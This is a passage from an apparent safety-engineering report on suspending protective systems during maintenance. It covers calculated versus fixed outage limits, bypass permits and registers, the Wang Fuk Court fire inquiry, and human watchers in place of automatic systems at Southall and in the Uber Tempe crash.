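When other equipment goes out of service, staff must rerun the model to account for everything that is currently unavailable, because adding up separate results would miss combinations like the pressure vessel without either of its protections. For planned work, they must rerun it before they start work on the second piece of equipment. After an unexpected failure, they have up to 12 hours, or less if the failed equipment has a shorter fixed limit.

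Suppose a second failure on day ten raises the added risk from 0.0002 to 0.0008 a year. The first ten days have used 0.0000055 of the risk budget. The remaining 0.0000045 will last about two more days at the new rate, so the deadline moves from day 18 to day 12. Waiting twelve hours to recalculate would use a quarter of the time left, which is a good reason to do it sooner.

Three further rules cover cases where the calculation could mislead. The plant cannot use the calculation if a safety function is lost completely, for example because both duplicate pumps are out. If one pump fails unexpectedly, the other might have the same fault. Staff who cannot rule this out before the fixed limit expires must either raise the risk in the model or take extra measures to support the working pump. The plant must also track the risk from all its extended outages over 52 weeks, so that a series of outages,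 each within its own budget, does not add up to an unacceptable total.

### Fixed limits for aircraft and fire systems

Airlines do not calculate a new limit each time something breaks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, approves a minimum equipment list for each airline, which sets out what may be out of order at take-off and on what conditions. An aircraft with faulty equipment that is not on the list may not take off. According to FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), every item that affects safety belongs to one of four repair categories:

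| Category | Time allowed for repair | Can the airline extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set individually for each item | No |
| B | 3 days | Once, by up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | Once, by up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | No |

The day someone records the fault does not count toward the time limit. If a mechanic records a category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the three days run from the start of 27 January to the end of 29 January. The airline must tell the FAA within 24 hours of granting itself an extension, and any further extension needs the FAA's approval. The FAA can withdraw the privilege of self-granted extensions from an airline that abuses it.

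The conditions attached to an item on the minimum equipment list often reduce risk more than the time limit does. For example, an aircraft can fly without working de-icing equipment if it avoids icing conditions. This restriction reduces the demand rate almost to zero, so ten days of such flights add hardly any risk. The time limit is still useful because it forces the airline to make the repair, and the FAA's guidance is clear that the list is not meant for indefinite operation with faulty equipment.

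A list is weaker than a risk model when several things are broken. Two faults on an aircraft can each be acceptable alone but dangerous together. The FAA expects staff to be aware of how one fault can affect another system and to consider what else might fail during the flight, but it leaves this to their judgement.

Fire codes set limits in hours, and exceeding them triggers extra measures but does not necessarily end the suspension. The Joint Commission's *Notification/Fire Watch*, guidance from an organisation that accredits American healthcare providers, allows fire alarms to be off for four hours in a 24-hour period and sprinklers for ten. After that, the building must be evacuated or have a fire watch, in which trained people patrol for signs of fire. The hours are cumulative, so a hospital that shuts off its sprinklers for eight hours and then for another three the same evening has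 exceeded the limit.

Some authorities are stricter. The Minnesota Department of Health says the state's fire code requires a building's managers to notify the local fire official immediately, however short the outage, and the official can require an evacuation or a fire watch. The City of Seattle's *Fire Watch and Out of Service Fire Protection Systems* (2022) requires a fire watch for any outage, planned or not. So a two-hour sprinkler repair requires a fire watch in Seattle but might not elsewhere.

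These limits are far shorter than the calculated ones, such as the 80 days that Bridges and Massello's table allows for an automatic water system that suppresses fires inside process equipment. The difference is partly because hospital patients cannot leave quickly. The limits also have different purposes, since 80 days is the longest that equipment may go without substitute protection, while ten hours is the point at which people have to take over. If a fire watch costs little and works at all, it makes sense to start one long before the added risk reaches any allowable limit.

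### Weak points in the arithmetic

The demand rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Ten years without a demand is compatible with a true rate as high as three in ten years, which is three times the assumed rate. An estimate can be much further out than that, as Buncefield shows, where the gauge was sticking at a rate of about 50 times a year. If the supervisors missed one in ten of these faults, there would have been five demands a year on the trip, 50 times as many as for the example tank, and a week without the trip would have carried about a one in ten chance of an overflow. Hardly any measured demand rates exist for AI monitors.

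When the rate is uncertain, the time limit should be based on the average of the possible rates rather than the best guess, because the average determines the risk during a short suspension. Suppose engineers think rates of one in 100 years, one in ten years and one a year are equally likely. The middle rate is 0.1 a year, but the average is 0.37, so a limit based on the middle rate would be nearly four times too long.

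The timing of the outage also affects the risk, because a yearly demand rate averages over busy and quiet periods. If the tank fills for only a tenth of the year, all its demands fall within that tenth. Eight hours without the trip then carries ten times the calculated risk during a delivery and almost none between deliveries. Bridges' method also relies on a low demand rate, which his poster assumes is at most one a year. He considers this true of more than 95% of accident scenarios.

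Maintenance can raise the demand rate or weaken the protections still in service. Under NRC's inspection procedure, inspectors consider whether a maintenance error could start an accident. They also walk through the plant to check that workers have not blocked sprinklers, opened a flood barrier or brought in temporary equipment that creates a new danger. A model that only removes the equipment under repair leaves out these effects, so the calculated time limit will be too long.

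The risk models can be wrong or out of date. NRC staff visited eight nuclear sites that had volunteered to show how they maintain their models. The plants were generally doing this well enough, but the staff found some gaps. One plant had installed two emergency diesel generators with a controller that required both to run. Its model treated one generator as sufficient, which was true only if operators overrode the controller, and left out the chance that they would fail to do so. Another plant's most recent data came from January 2016. Its engineers said they had been busy introducing the risk-based programmes that depend on the model, and nobody had checked how the old data affected the calculated time limits.

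A formula can also give too long a time limit if it assumes that equipment fails at a constant rate. Bridges and Massello used such a formula to calculate how long a company could postpone the routine test of a relief valve, and the result was at least 2.4 years. Test results from real valves supported a delay of only about half a year, because valves fail more often as they age. Bridges and Massello published the longer figures only to warn against this approach.

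Repeated renewals can make the total risk far too high even when each calculation is correct. An eight-day suspension of the tank's trip adds about 0.002 to the risk. If managers renew it 26 times, the trip is off for seven months and the added risk reaches 0.058. The total therefore needs a limit, as well as each suspension. Bridges and Massello allow one bypass a year, and NRC requires plants to track the total over 52 weeks. The 24-hour window for fire systems is much less effective, because sprinklers that are off for nine hours every day never reach the ten-hour threshold, yet are out of service 37.5% of the time.

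### Fixed or calculated limits

The best argument for fixed limits is that anyone can check them. A night-shift supervisor can tell whether ten hours have passed. Checking a calculated limit requires understanding the model, its data and the current state of the plant. A company that wants to keep operating can also often justify assuming a lower demand rate or a more reliable watcher, and a threefold improvement in either triples the time allowed. A fixed limit can't be extended this way, and it also limits exposure to dangers that nobody thought to include in the model.

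Supporters of calculation can reply that fixed limits rely on the same guesses without stating them. An NRC task group acknowledged that the fixed times for nuclear equipment came from engineering judgement. These times may be too long when other equipment is also out of service, and too short when the equipment hardly matters. A limit that is too short can also be dangerous, because it can lead to a rushed repair or an unnecessary shutdown.

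Fixed limits can also be extended. Southern Nuclear, which operates the Hatch plant in Georgia, asked NRC in its *License Amendment Request to Revise the Required Actions of Technical Specifications 3.8.1* for a one-time extension from 14 to 19 days for work on the plant's emergency diesel generators. Airlines can double some of their limits without asking first. If people are going to extend limits anyway, a calculation at least shows them how much risk the extra days add.

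The reply is convincing about where limits should come from, but less so about who should change them during a job. Calculations are most trustworthy when people do them beforehand and someone independent has time to check the demand rate. Once the protection is off, staff have a reason to find more time, and a fixed deadline is harder to argue with. With Bridges and Massello's table, engineers calculate the allowed days once and supervisors then treat them as fixed. The NRC's method gives plants more freedom during an outage, but the 30-day cap applies whatever the model shows. For a plant without a good risk model or reliable demand data, a short fixed limit is the better choice.

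## Authorising, announcing and renewing a suspension

After managers decide how the operation will run and how long the protection may stay off, someone has to approve the suspension, and everyone who relies on the protection has to know about it. AIChE recommends using a bypass permit to specify the controls, prevent clashes with other work and tell everyone else about the job.

### Who asks and who approves

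The technician or contractor who will do the work normally requests the suspension, since they know what they need to disconnect. Someone else should approve it, preferably a person who is responsible for the safety of the operation and gains nothing if the work finishes on time.

An independent approver can still make bad decisions when overloaded. AIChE warns that time pressure and complicated jobs push approvers towards a "seems OK to proceed" attitude, and that permit systems break down more often in these conditions. It also advises caution about issuing permits while the plant is unstable, and advises against combining a bypass with an unusual process change. Both situations make it more likely that the safety system will be needed while it is off.

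A company sometimes needs the regulator's approval to suspend a protection. eCFR's *General platform operations*, the federal rule for American offshore oil and gas platforms, lets the operator bypass ordinary safety devices for start-up, maintenance or testing. But the operator needs the regulator's approval to bypass any part of the emergency systems for a start-up. These systems include the emergency shutdown, the fire and gas detectors and the valves that close a well below the surface.

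The rule treats maintenance differently. An operator may bypass parts of the emergency shutdown without asking first, but must take precautions that give the same level of protection as before. This wording is stricter than the IEC test, which requires only adequate measures, but it leaves the operator to judge whether a few people with radios are equivalent to an automatic shutdown. An operator who wants to keep producing may be lenient.

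### What the permit states

A permit for work on the example tank's trip could fit on one page. It would need to state:

- the exact device, with its tag number and location;
- everything else that stops working when technicians disconnect it;
- why the work requires the bypass, and who will do it;
- when the bypass starts and when the permit expires;
- the highest filling rate allowed during the bypass;
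- who will watch the level, and what that person must do if it keeps rising;
- who will restore the trip, and who will check it.

AIChE wants clear labels on equipment so that technicians bypass only the intended device. Labels are less useful when the correct switch also feeds something that its label does not mention, so somebody has to trace the wiring or test the neighbouring systems before signing the permit.

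If a person is substituting for the trip by watching a second gauge chosen at short notice, AIChE advises inspecting the gauge and verifying that it works before the bypass begins. Otherwise the site may replace a working trip with a broken gauge.

### Locks, flags and registers

A permit system does not physically stop anyone from switching off a protection without a permit, so AIChE recommends locks on the valves that isolate safety devices, with control over who holds the keys, and passwords on programmable equipment. For start-up bypasses, it suggests a timer that restores the protection automatically. Locks also help identify who opened a valve, since it was presumably the person with the key. A password that the whole shift knows neither prevents unauthorised bypasses nor helps identify who made them.

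Under the offshore rule, operators may take only the minimum number of devices out of service and must also flag each one visibly. Someone must monitor the bypassed function until the device is working again. On platforms with pneumatic or simple electrical controls, this person stands at the control panel, the bypassed device or the equipment it normally monitors. They must be able to see all the relevant operating conditions and to shut in production, which means closing the wells.

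On a computer-controlled platform, the watcher sits at a control station that displays the bypass and can override it to shut in production. The watcher must stay in constant contact with the people doing the work. If the screens cannot show every relevant condition, other staff must read the gauges on site and report back.

The rule sets no maximum number of hours for a bypass, but it encourages companies to keep bypasses short by requiring them to assign someone to watch the panel for as long as a device is off. This incentive disappears if that person would be at the panel anyway.

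Only people who walk past a flag see it, so a plant with many devices also needs a single register of every protection that is currently off. The register should give each permit's expiry time and the name of the person responsible. Before approving a new bypass, a supervisor can check the register to see whether another protection against the same accident is already off. Bridges and Massello would never allow both to be off at once. The register also makes overdue work easy to spot.

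But a register lists only the suspensions people have declared. A missing padlock could disable the high-level switch at Buncefield without anyone knowing, so no register would have included it. Someone therefore has to walk round from time to time and compare the register with the actual positions of the switches and valves.

### Telling everyone who relies on it

A suspension that lasts longer than a shift will pass to people who did not plan it. They need to go through the register with the outgoing staff in person and agree what they will do if a demand occurs. Handover also matters over longer periods, because a supervisor who understands the arrangement may go on leave or move to another site.

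People other than the operators also need to know about a suspension. Train drivers or a building's residents may behave differently if they know the protection is off, and the emergency services will otherwise plan on the assumption that it works. AIChE stresses constant communication between the control room, the operators and the people doing the work. Technicians can easily assume that everyone has been told, as at Überlingen in Germany in 2002, when an air traffic controller did not know that maintenance had degraded his collision warning.

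People need to know which protection they have lost. A poster that only announces repairs to a water tank gives residents no reason to think that their fire alarm is not working.

### The tank repair at Wang Fuk Court

Hong Kong's worst fire in decades followed a suspension in which nearly all of these steps went wrong. It broke out on 26 November 2025 at Wang Fuk Court, an estate of eight residential towers in Tai Po district, and killed 168 people. An Independent Committee, appointed by the government and led by a judge, held public hearings and published its report on 29 October 2026.

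The estate was undergoing a major renovation. China Daily (2026) reports that the fire water tanks of all eight towers were empty because of tiling work that a witness called "uncommon". The main contractor, Prestige Construction & Engineering, had hired a registered fire contractor to notify the Fire Services Department that the hydrants and hose reels were out of service.

*宏福苑報告｜無檢查即簽消防系統關閉通知書 批中華發展不可原諒*, an account of the committee's findings by the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that the fire contractor's quotation covered filing shutdown notices for an expected period of one year. Its staff did not look at the system before filing, switch it off themselves or inspect it afterwards. Whenever a 14-day notice was about to run out, the company filed another without asking why the work needed longer. The director's barrister conceded to the committee that his client had been a rubber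 stamp.

The company filed 93 notices between 7 April 2025 and the day of the fire. Cheng and Chen reported that earlier testimony at the hearings had put the number at 85. Covering that period without a gap takes 17 consecutive 14-day notices, so there were 16 renewals at which somebody could have asked why the work was delayed. A 14-day limit that anyone can renew by filing a form does not reduce the total risk of a seven-month suspension.

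Someone could have questioned the first notice. *Day 10 of Tai Po probe*, by Chen, Cheng and Wong, reports testimony from an assistant director of the Fire Services Department that contractors can drain rooftop tanks without shutting down the fire systems.

### One switch for the pumps and the alarm

On Prestige's instructions, an electrician employed by the estate's management company cut the power to the fire pumps. The same main switch supplied the fire alarm, the committee's lead counsel explained in The Standard's *Oversight failures exposed as fire safety systems found disabled for months*. A repair to the water supply therefore silenced the alarms in all eight towers. The Standard reported from a later hearing that the notice to the Fire Services Department omitted the alarm shutdown. Anyone reading the notice would have concluded that residents had lost their hoses but would still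 hear a warning.

The committee held the management company mainly responsible for this error, according to HK01's *宏福苑報告｜電工關刀掣致警鐘不響 管理公司置邦須負主要責任*. The company should have trained its staff never to operate fire systems, and the staff followed Prestige's instructions without question. Its engineering supervisor knew that staff were not allowed to touch this equipment, but he was away from the estate from 2 April to 7 October 2025, and nobody properly supervised the technicians while he was gone. The first shutdown notice came five days after he left. The head of the estate office later told police that he had not known that the alarm was off or that anyone was filing notices.

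The Fire Services Department inspected the estate 26 times, but no inspector entered the pump room or looked at the switches, according to the committee's findings, reported in HK01's *宏福苑報告｜消防處巡查執法欠妥善監管 缺危機意識致風險累積*. The department receives about 300,000 shutdown notices and similar documents a year, so it can check only a sample. Its policy prioritised commercial buildings with many restaurants over occupied homes under renovation. An assistant director admitted in TVB News' *Wang Fuk Court fire inquiry* (2026) that the department had carried out no extra surprise inspections, even though renovation increases the risk.

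### The discovery a week before the fire

On 19 November, two workers from Victory Fire Engineering were replacing damaged call points, the buttons people press to raise the alarm. Victory was the management company's fire contractor and was not involved in the tank repair. One of the workers, an electrician, found the main breaker for the pumps and alarm switched off in every tower, according to China Daily (2026). His colleague told their director, who sent him to ask the estate office.

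The office replied that another fire contractor had turned the switches off for the tank repair. At a hearing covered by RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, the colleague testified that he had asked to see the notices and the staff had not produced any. He could not test the new call points without power. Victory did not restore the alarm or tell the Fire Services Department.

He understandably accepted the explanation, because another contractor had filed notices and the tanks were under repair. But the notices covered only the hydrants, and everyone at the estate treated them as permission for anything that was off. With a register in the pump room, he could have seen within a minute that nobody had authorised switching off the alarm.

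The committee concluded that Victory should have tried to restart the alarm temporarily, or at least told the department. The alarm could "almost certainly" have been working a week later if Victory had taken either step and the management company had done its duty.

A resident who tried to fight the fire with a hose got no water. The firefighting commanders who arrived did not know which systems were disabled and had no official guidelines for evacuating people when alarms fail, according to *Fire commanders admit to evacuation gaps with inactive alarms* (Shi, 2026). Their department had been receiving notices about the hydrants since April, but the information had not reached the commanders.

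### How much the silent alarms mattered

The committee put most of the blame elsewhere. A cigarette probably started the fire, according to Reuters' list of the report's main findings, reprinted in The Straits Times' *Who is to blame for Hong Kong's deadly 2025 fire?* The owners had asked Prestige to work in phases, but it wrapped all eight towers at once in scaffolding and combustible materials, which helped the fire spread rapidly. The list does not include the alarms.

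The escape routes were also compromised. Prestige had cut openings for its workers into the fire-resistant staircases, according to The Standard's *Independent inquiry condemns contractor and consultant over deadly Wang Fuk Court fire*. The head of the government's fire investigation told the hearing that heat and smoke poured into the stairwells and drove people on the upper floors back into their flats (RTHK, 2026). Burning debris blocked the exits at the bottom. About 90% of the dead were in two neighbouring towers, and many of the dead in one of these were inside their flats.

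An alarm could have helped only people who had time to leave before the stairs filled with smoke. If the call points were the only way to trigger it, someone would first have had to press one.

Residents of Wang Fuk Court needed an alarm more than most. Foam boards had covered their windows for about 15 months and blocked their view, which could itself have delayed their escape, according to Lai in *Wang Fuk Court fire report uncovers six major deficiencies in departments*. People who might otherwise have seen flames or smoke outside had to rely on being told. HK01 lists the delayed evacuation among the reasons for the high death toll. The Standard reported that when a fire alarm interrupted a hearing, the committee's chairman suggested that a working alarm at the estate might have changed the outcome.

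The committee used "almost certainly" about whether the alarm could have been working, not about how many people it would have saved. The combustible materials and smoke-filled stairs seem to have made the fire a disaster, and the silent alarms probably made it worse by taking away some people's chance to leave early. No one can reliably estimate how many people lost that chance without knowing when each staircase became impassable.

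### Checks that would have exposed the failures

Each failure at Wang Fuk Court had a simple check that could have exposed it.

| Failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The shutdown was unnecessary for draining the tanks | The approver makes the contractor explain why each system has to go off |
| One switch cut both pumps and alarm | Someone presses a call point as soon as the pumps are off |
| The notice did not declare the alarm | An inspector compares the notice with the switches in the pump room |
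| The contractor renewed the notices without visiting | Each renewal needs a site visit and a report on progress |
| The workers found the switches off but saw no paperwork | They report it to the fire department the same day |
| Fire commanders did not know what was off | The department passes current shutdowns to crews before they arrive |

Pressing a call point is the best of these checks. It takes about a minute, needs no knowledge of the wiring and does not depend on the honesty of whoever filled in the form. Asking for more paperwork would have achieved much less, because a company that files 93 notices without a visit would presumably have filled in a longer form without one too.

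The volume of notices is an obstacle, but less of one for long suspensions. If inspectors test the equipment after a random 5% of notices, a suspension that runs through 17 notices has a 58% chance of at least one test. Testing after 10% raises the chance to 83%. The department's 26 visits would have been more than enough if inspectors had tested the alarm on any of them while it was off.

Inspections also work better unannounced. Lai reported that inspectors of the renovation gave advance notice, which allowed the contractor to replace materials that broke the rules before the inspectors arrived. A switched-off alarm is harder to hide because someone has to restore the power, but a contractor with advance notice can do that for the inspection and switch the alarm off again afterwards.

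### Hong Kong's rules before and after

Contractors in Hong Kong do not need permission to shut down a fire system. An administrative circular tells them to notify the Fire Services Department within 24 hours after shutting down a major system overnight or for 24 hours continuously, and to take extra precautions. The nine types of major system include alarms, sprinklers, and hydrants and hose reels. In May 2026, the Security Bureau and Fire Services Department's *Proposed Amendments to the Fire Services Ordinance* (2026) called this arrangement unsatisfactory and proposed requiring approval in advance.

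The new requirement would apply when a major system is off for more than four consecutive hours between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The contractor would first need authorisation from the building's "responsible person", a category that includes owners and management companies. The contractor would then apply to the department at least three working days ahead, giving the reason, the expected length, the systems affected and the extra precautions already in place. The department would inspect the site before deciding. In an emergency, the contractor could act first and notify the department as soon as practicable.

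The threshold focuses on the hours when people are asleep, which makes sense if inspectors are scarce. But a contractor could shut down an alarm at 7 a.m. and restore it at 3 a.m. the next day, 20 hours later, without asking anyone. The fire at Wang Fuk Court took place in the afternoon, although a shutdown that lasted for months would certainly have crossed the threshold.

A harder problem is that approval covers only what the contractor declares. An application to shut down the hydrants at Wang Fuk Court might have looked reasonable, and it would not have mentioned the alarm. The inspection would have found that the alarm was dead only if the power was already off and the inspector tested systems that were supposed to be working. The inspection is more likely to come before the shutdown, in which case someone would have to go back afterwards.

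Other parts of the proposal address this more directly, requiring a contractor who discovers that a major system is defective to notify the department within 24 hours, and the department to inspect within another 24. Under such a rule, Victory's discovery on 19 November should have brought an inspector to the estate by 21 November, five days before the fire. The wording should make clear that a system without power counts as defective, because a contractor could otherwise argue that the alarm was merely switched off.

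The government also wants fire alarms inspected every six months instead of every twelve. Victory carried out the estate's annual inspection in March 2025. Under the six-month schedule, the next alarm check would have fallen around September, when notices for the hydrants had been running for five months.

The proposal would also make it an offence to interfere with a fire system wilfully or recklessly. A fire official told the committee that the management company had acted unlawfully in turning off the switch. However, the consultation paper acknowledges that existing law allows only registered contractors to maintain fire systems but does not prohibit others from interfering with them. A clear offence would remove that ambiguity, though it might not have deterred an electrician who did not realise he was silencing an alarm.

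The strongest practical objection is the workload. If just 1% of the documents the department receives each year became applications for long night-time shutdowns, it would have to make about eight site visits a day. If it has too few inspectors, it will either delay repairs or approve applications without checking them properly. A hurried official approval could be worse than none because everyone would trust it. The four-hour threshold reduces this risk because contractors who finish before the late evening don't need to apply.

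Of 506 valid public submissions on the plans, 477 were favourable, according to the government's *Fire services laws set for amendment* (2026). The secretary for security moved the second reading of the amendment bill on 2 December 2026, as 陳 reported in *保安局長動議二讀消防修例草案* (2026). The bill is not yet law, but the department has already become stricter. Its director told the committee that contractors must now justify their shutdowns, according to Chen and Wong in *Contractors must justify shutdowns under tighter scrutiny*.

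The committee backed prior approval too, and recommended tamper-evident seals and warning labels for pump-room switches, according to HK01's *宏福苑報告｜提120項改革建議 堵塞監管漏洞 打擊圍標犯罪*. A label reading "also supplies the fire alarm" might have stopped the electrician from cutting the power. If he had cut it anyway, the next person in the pump room would have known from the broken seal that something was wrong.

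## Using people in place of the automatic system

A common compensating measure is to assign a person to watch for whatever the missing protection would have detected. People are flexible and available at short notice, but they fail more often than most of the equipment they replace, and they become less reliable during long periods when nothing happens. Their performance depends largely on how managers set up the job and how much time it leaves them to react.

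### What the substitute needs

The person replacing the automatic system should have no other work while it is off. A supervisor who answers the phone while watching a tank will sometimes be on the phone when someone needs to act.

The substitute also has to be able to see, hear or smell signs of the danger, or get the information from someone else. At Ufton, in southern England, an attendant was working a level crossing by hand in September 2011 during engineering work. The attendant could do the job but needed the signaller to say when to lower the barriers. The signaller did not do so for the first train, which arrived with the barriers still up and could have hit a car.

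People also need to know when they are replacing the automatic system. In 2014, a driver at Greenford, in west London, passed two red signals without any automatic braking. The train's protection system had isolated itself when he prepared the train for departure, and the only sign was a flashing light in the cab.

The watcher has to notice the danger, decide what it means and act on it in the few minutes available. Finding a manager to give permission would use up some of that time, so the watcher needs the authority to stop the operation alone, and managers must not punish a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. A radio or phone has to work where the watcher stands, which someone can check in a minute beforehand.

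Finally, the watcher needs someone to take over during breaks. One person cannot cover an eight-hour shift without leaving, so a plan that names only one watcher has unrecorded gaps in coverage.

### A fire watch, step by step

A fire watch begins before anyone shuts off the alarm or sprinklers. The organiser plans a route through every area the system covers, including plant rooms and roof spaces, and gives the watcher the keys. The watcher learns where the exits and extinguishers are, and how to wake people without the building's alarm, for example with an air horn.

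Once the system is off, the fire watcher walks the route repeatedly, looking and smelling for smoke, checking that exits are clear and writing down the time at each point. A watcher who finds a fire warns the occupants and calls the fire service. The watcher should consider using an extinguisher only after doing both, and only if the fire is small and there is a clear way out. The next watcher takes over in person, and the patrols continue until someone has shown that the system works again.

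A longer patrol route delays detection. If a circuit takes 30 minutes, a fire that starts at a random moment burns for 15 minutes on average before the watcher passes, and sometimes for 30. If one watcher covers eight towers and spends 15 minutes in each, they return to each tower only every two hours, so the average delay is an hour. A smoke detector in the same place would usually respond within minutes. In blocks of flats, the watcher sees only the corridors and stairs, so a fire behind a closed front door can grow unnoticed until smoke gets out.

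A patrol can partly replace an alarm, but it is a poor replacement for sprinklers because a person with an extinguisher cannot suppress a fire as well as sprinklers can. If the sprinklers are off but the alarm still works, the patrol is mainly useful for preventing fires by stopping people from welding, and for keeping exits clear.

### A control-room watch, step by step

For the example tank, the watcher sits at a screen while technicians work on the trip. Before the technicians disconnect it, the watcher agrees on the level at which filling must stop, tests the radio link to a worker at the inlet valve, and has that worker close the valve once to time it.

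During the delivery, the watcher writes down the level at fixed intervals and compares it with the expected level. At 900 cubic metres an hour, the contents should rise by 75 cubic metres every five minutes. If the reading has not moved, the fuel is going somewhere else or the gauge has stuck, and the watcher stops the delivery in either case. The gauge at Buncefield stuck about two and a half hours before petrol was seen escaping. Waiting for a high reading would not have revealed the fault, but a watcher who compared readings every five minutes would have had about 30 chances to notice it.

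Writing down readings also gives the watcher something to do, whereas just watching the screen is the same task as waiting for an alarm that may never sound.

Near the top of the tank, five minutes between readings is too long. The 150 cubic metres of space above the high-high mark fills in ten minutes. Suppose the watcher takes a minute to confirm the reading and another to reach the worker, who needs two minutes to close the valve. That leaves six minutes to notice the problem, so a reading every two minutes gives three chances.

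### One failure in ten

Layers-of-protection analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of separate safeguards, as in Goteti's pressure vessel. Analysts usually assume that a human response fails once in ten demands, which is also HSE's typical figure. Companies can buy trips designed to fail only once in 100 or once in 1,000 demands. The table applies these figures to the example tank, where a demand occurs once in ten years.

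| What meets the demand | Failures on demand | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Trip built to the higher standard | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 years |
| Trip built to the lower standard | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years |
| Person | 1 in 10 | 100 years |
| Nothing | Every demand | 10 years |

The tank therefore becomes ten times as dangerous when the watcher replaces one trip and 100 times as dangerous when the same watcher replaces the other. This is a reason to be stricter about suspending the best protections, although a short suspension may still add little total risk.

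A second watcher helps less than it would if the two people's failures were independent, because they probably read the same gauge, talk to each other and get tired at the same time. If each person misses one demand in ten, the pair would miss one in 100 with independent failures, but one in 20 if the second person misses half of what the first one misses.

The assumption that a watcher fails one time in ten is a convention, and it may be too generous when he has no alarm to prompt him. Managers can test the watcher with drills in which a colleague reports a false high level and they see whether he orders the valve shut. It takes about 30 drills without a miss to show with reasonable confidence that the true failure rate is no worse than one in ten. Few sites will run that many, but even five would expose problems such as a broken radio or a watcher who thinks he needs permission to give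 the order.

### Southall

A railway accident in west London shows that when an automatic warning is unavailable, there may be little to replace it. On 19 September 1997, a high-speed passenger train from Swansea to Paddington passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train that was crossing its path. Seven people died.

The train should have had a working Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a caution or stop signal and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Staff had isolated it because of a fault. The train also had a newer system that could have stopped it automatically, but it was not switched on. The driver, who was alone in the cab, missed two caution signals and braked only when he saw the red one, too late to stop.

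The public inquiry blamed the driver for missing the signals and the train company for failing to find and repair the fault. It also criticised the lack of a rule to prevent a high-speed train from running normally with its warning system isolated. The driver was already supposed to look out for signals, and the system was a check in case the driver missed one. When the railway relied on the driver alone, it had in practice put nothing in the system's place.

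When a train's warning system is switched off, a second person in the cab might call out the signals, but only if that is their job. In March 2015, a steam-hauled excursion train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett, in western England. The crew had isolated the warning system to get round an automatic brake application, and doing so also left a second protection system unable to brake the train. The activity of other people in the cab distracted the driver, who missed the signal before the red one.

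### Tempe

Uber's test cars in Arizona had an operator in the driver's seat to take over from the experimental driving system in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a Volvo under the system's control, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents.

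The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does nothing. It switched off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Uber's system did not fully replace the car's factory braking system. When a hazard required hard braking, Uber's system waited one second in case the alarm was false, which also gave the operator a chance to take over. If the crash was unavoidable after that second, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact. This left the operator as the only protection in the cases where the factory system would have helped most.

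The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

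Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the factory system on. Automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and 20 versions of one accident are weak evidence of how often the system fails in general. But Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy. The woman would probably have survived if the system had been left on.

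Switching off the car's factory protection turned out to be avoidable. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, that protection stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes. It also found that switching off the factory system without replacing all its capabilities had removed a layer of safety.

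This order of blame is open to question. The same investigators describe people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If so, a lapse by some operator was predictable, and the decision to rely on one person mattered more than the choice of operator. Uber also had evidence of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, even though they checked the cameras inside the cars only occasionally, usually after someone had reported an operator. The company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash.

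About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had used a laptop to note unusual events, and a simpler tablet now let the operator in the driver's seat do both jobs. The change let Uber run more cars, but the sole operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet and no longer had a colleague who would have noticed them watching a television show.

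### How attention fails

Researchers call the underlying problem automation complacency: people monitor a system less carefully as they come to trust it. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they monitor a more reliable system less attentively. The effect is smaller in simple tasks.

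A tank with one demand in ten years is an extreme case. An eight-hour watch has about one chance in 11,000 of including a demand, so almost every watcher will finish the shift without seeing one and will learn not to expect one.

The Tempe recordings show one operator's attention in unusual detail. She had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down towards her phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile.

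However, these recordings are weak evidence that attention fades over the course of a shift. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the operator chose the distraction before a long stretch of monitoring could wear her down. The investigators found that tiredness did not play a part either. Shorter shifts alone would therefore not have prevented the crash. A habit learned over dozens of uneventful trips better explains her distraction.

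The length of each glance away can matter as much as the total time spent looking away. Suppose an operator has two seconds to start responding to a hazard and looks away for a third of the trip. If each glance lasts less than two seconds, the operator always looks up in time to see the hazard, though perhaps with little time left. If each glance lasts five seconds, the operator looks up too late for any hazard that appears in the first three, which amounts to a fifth of all hazards. With glances of 26.5 seconds, the share rises to 31%. Even with five-second glances, the operator would fail twice as often as the usual credit for a human response allows.

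After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. At 45 mph, the chime could come too late for the operator to avoid the hazard. The camera is probably more useful for breaking the habit of looking away, because the operator knows that a supervisor will learn of every long glance.

### Seven collisions at restricted speed

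American railroads also rely on crews' eyesight when they limit trains to restricted speed, at which a crew must be able to stop within half the distance they can see. The Federal Railroad Administration's advisory of September 2026 lists seven collisions in which crews appear to have broken this rule or disobeyed related signals. Its findings are preliminary.

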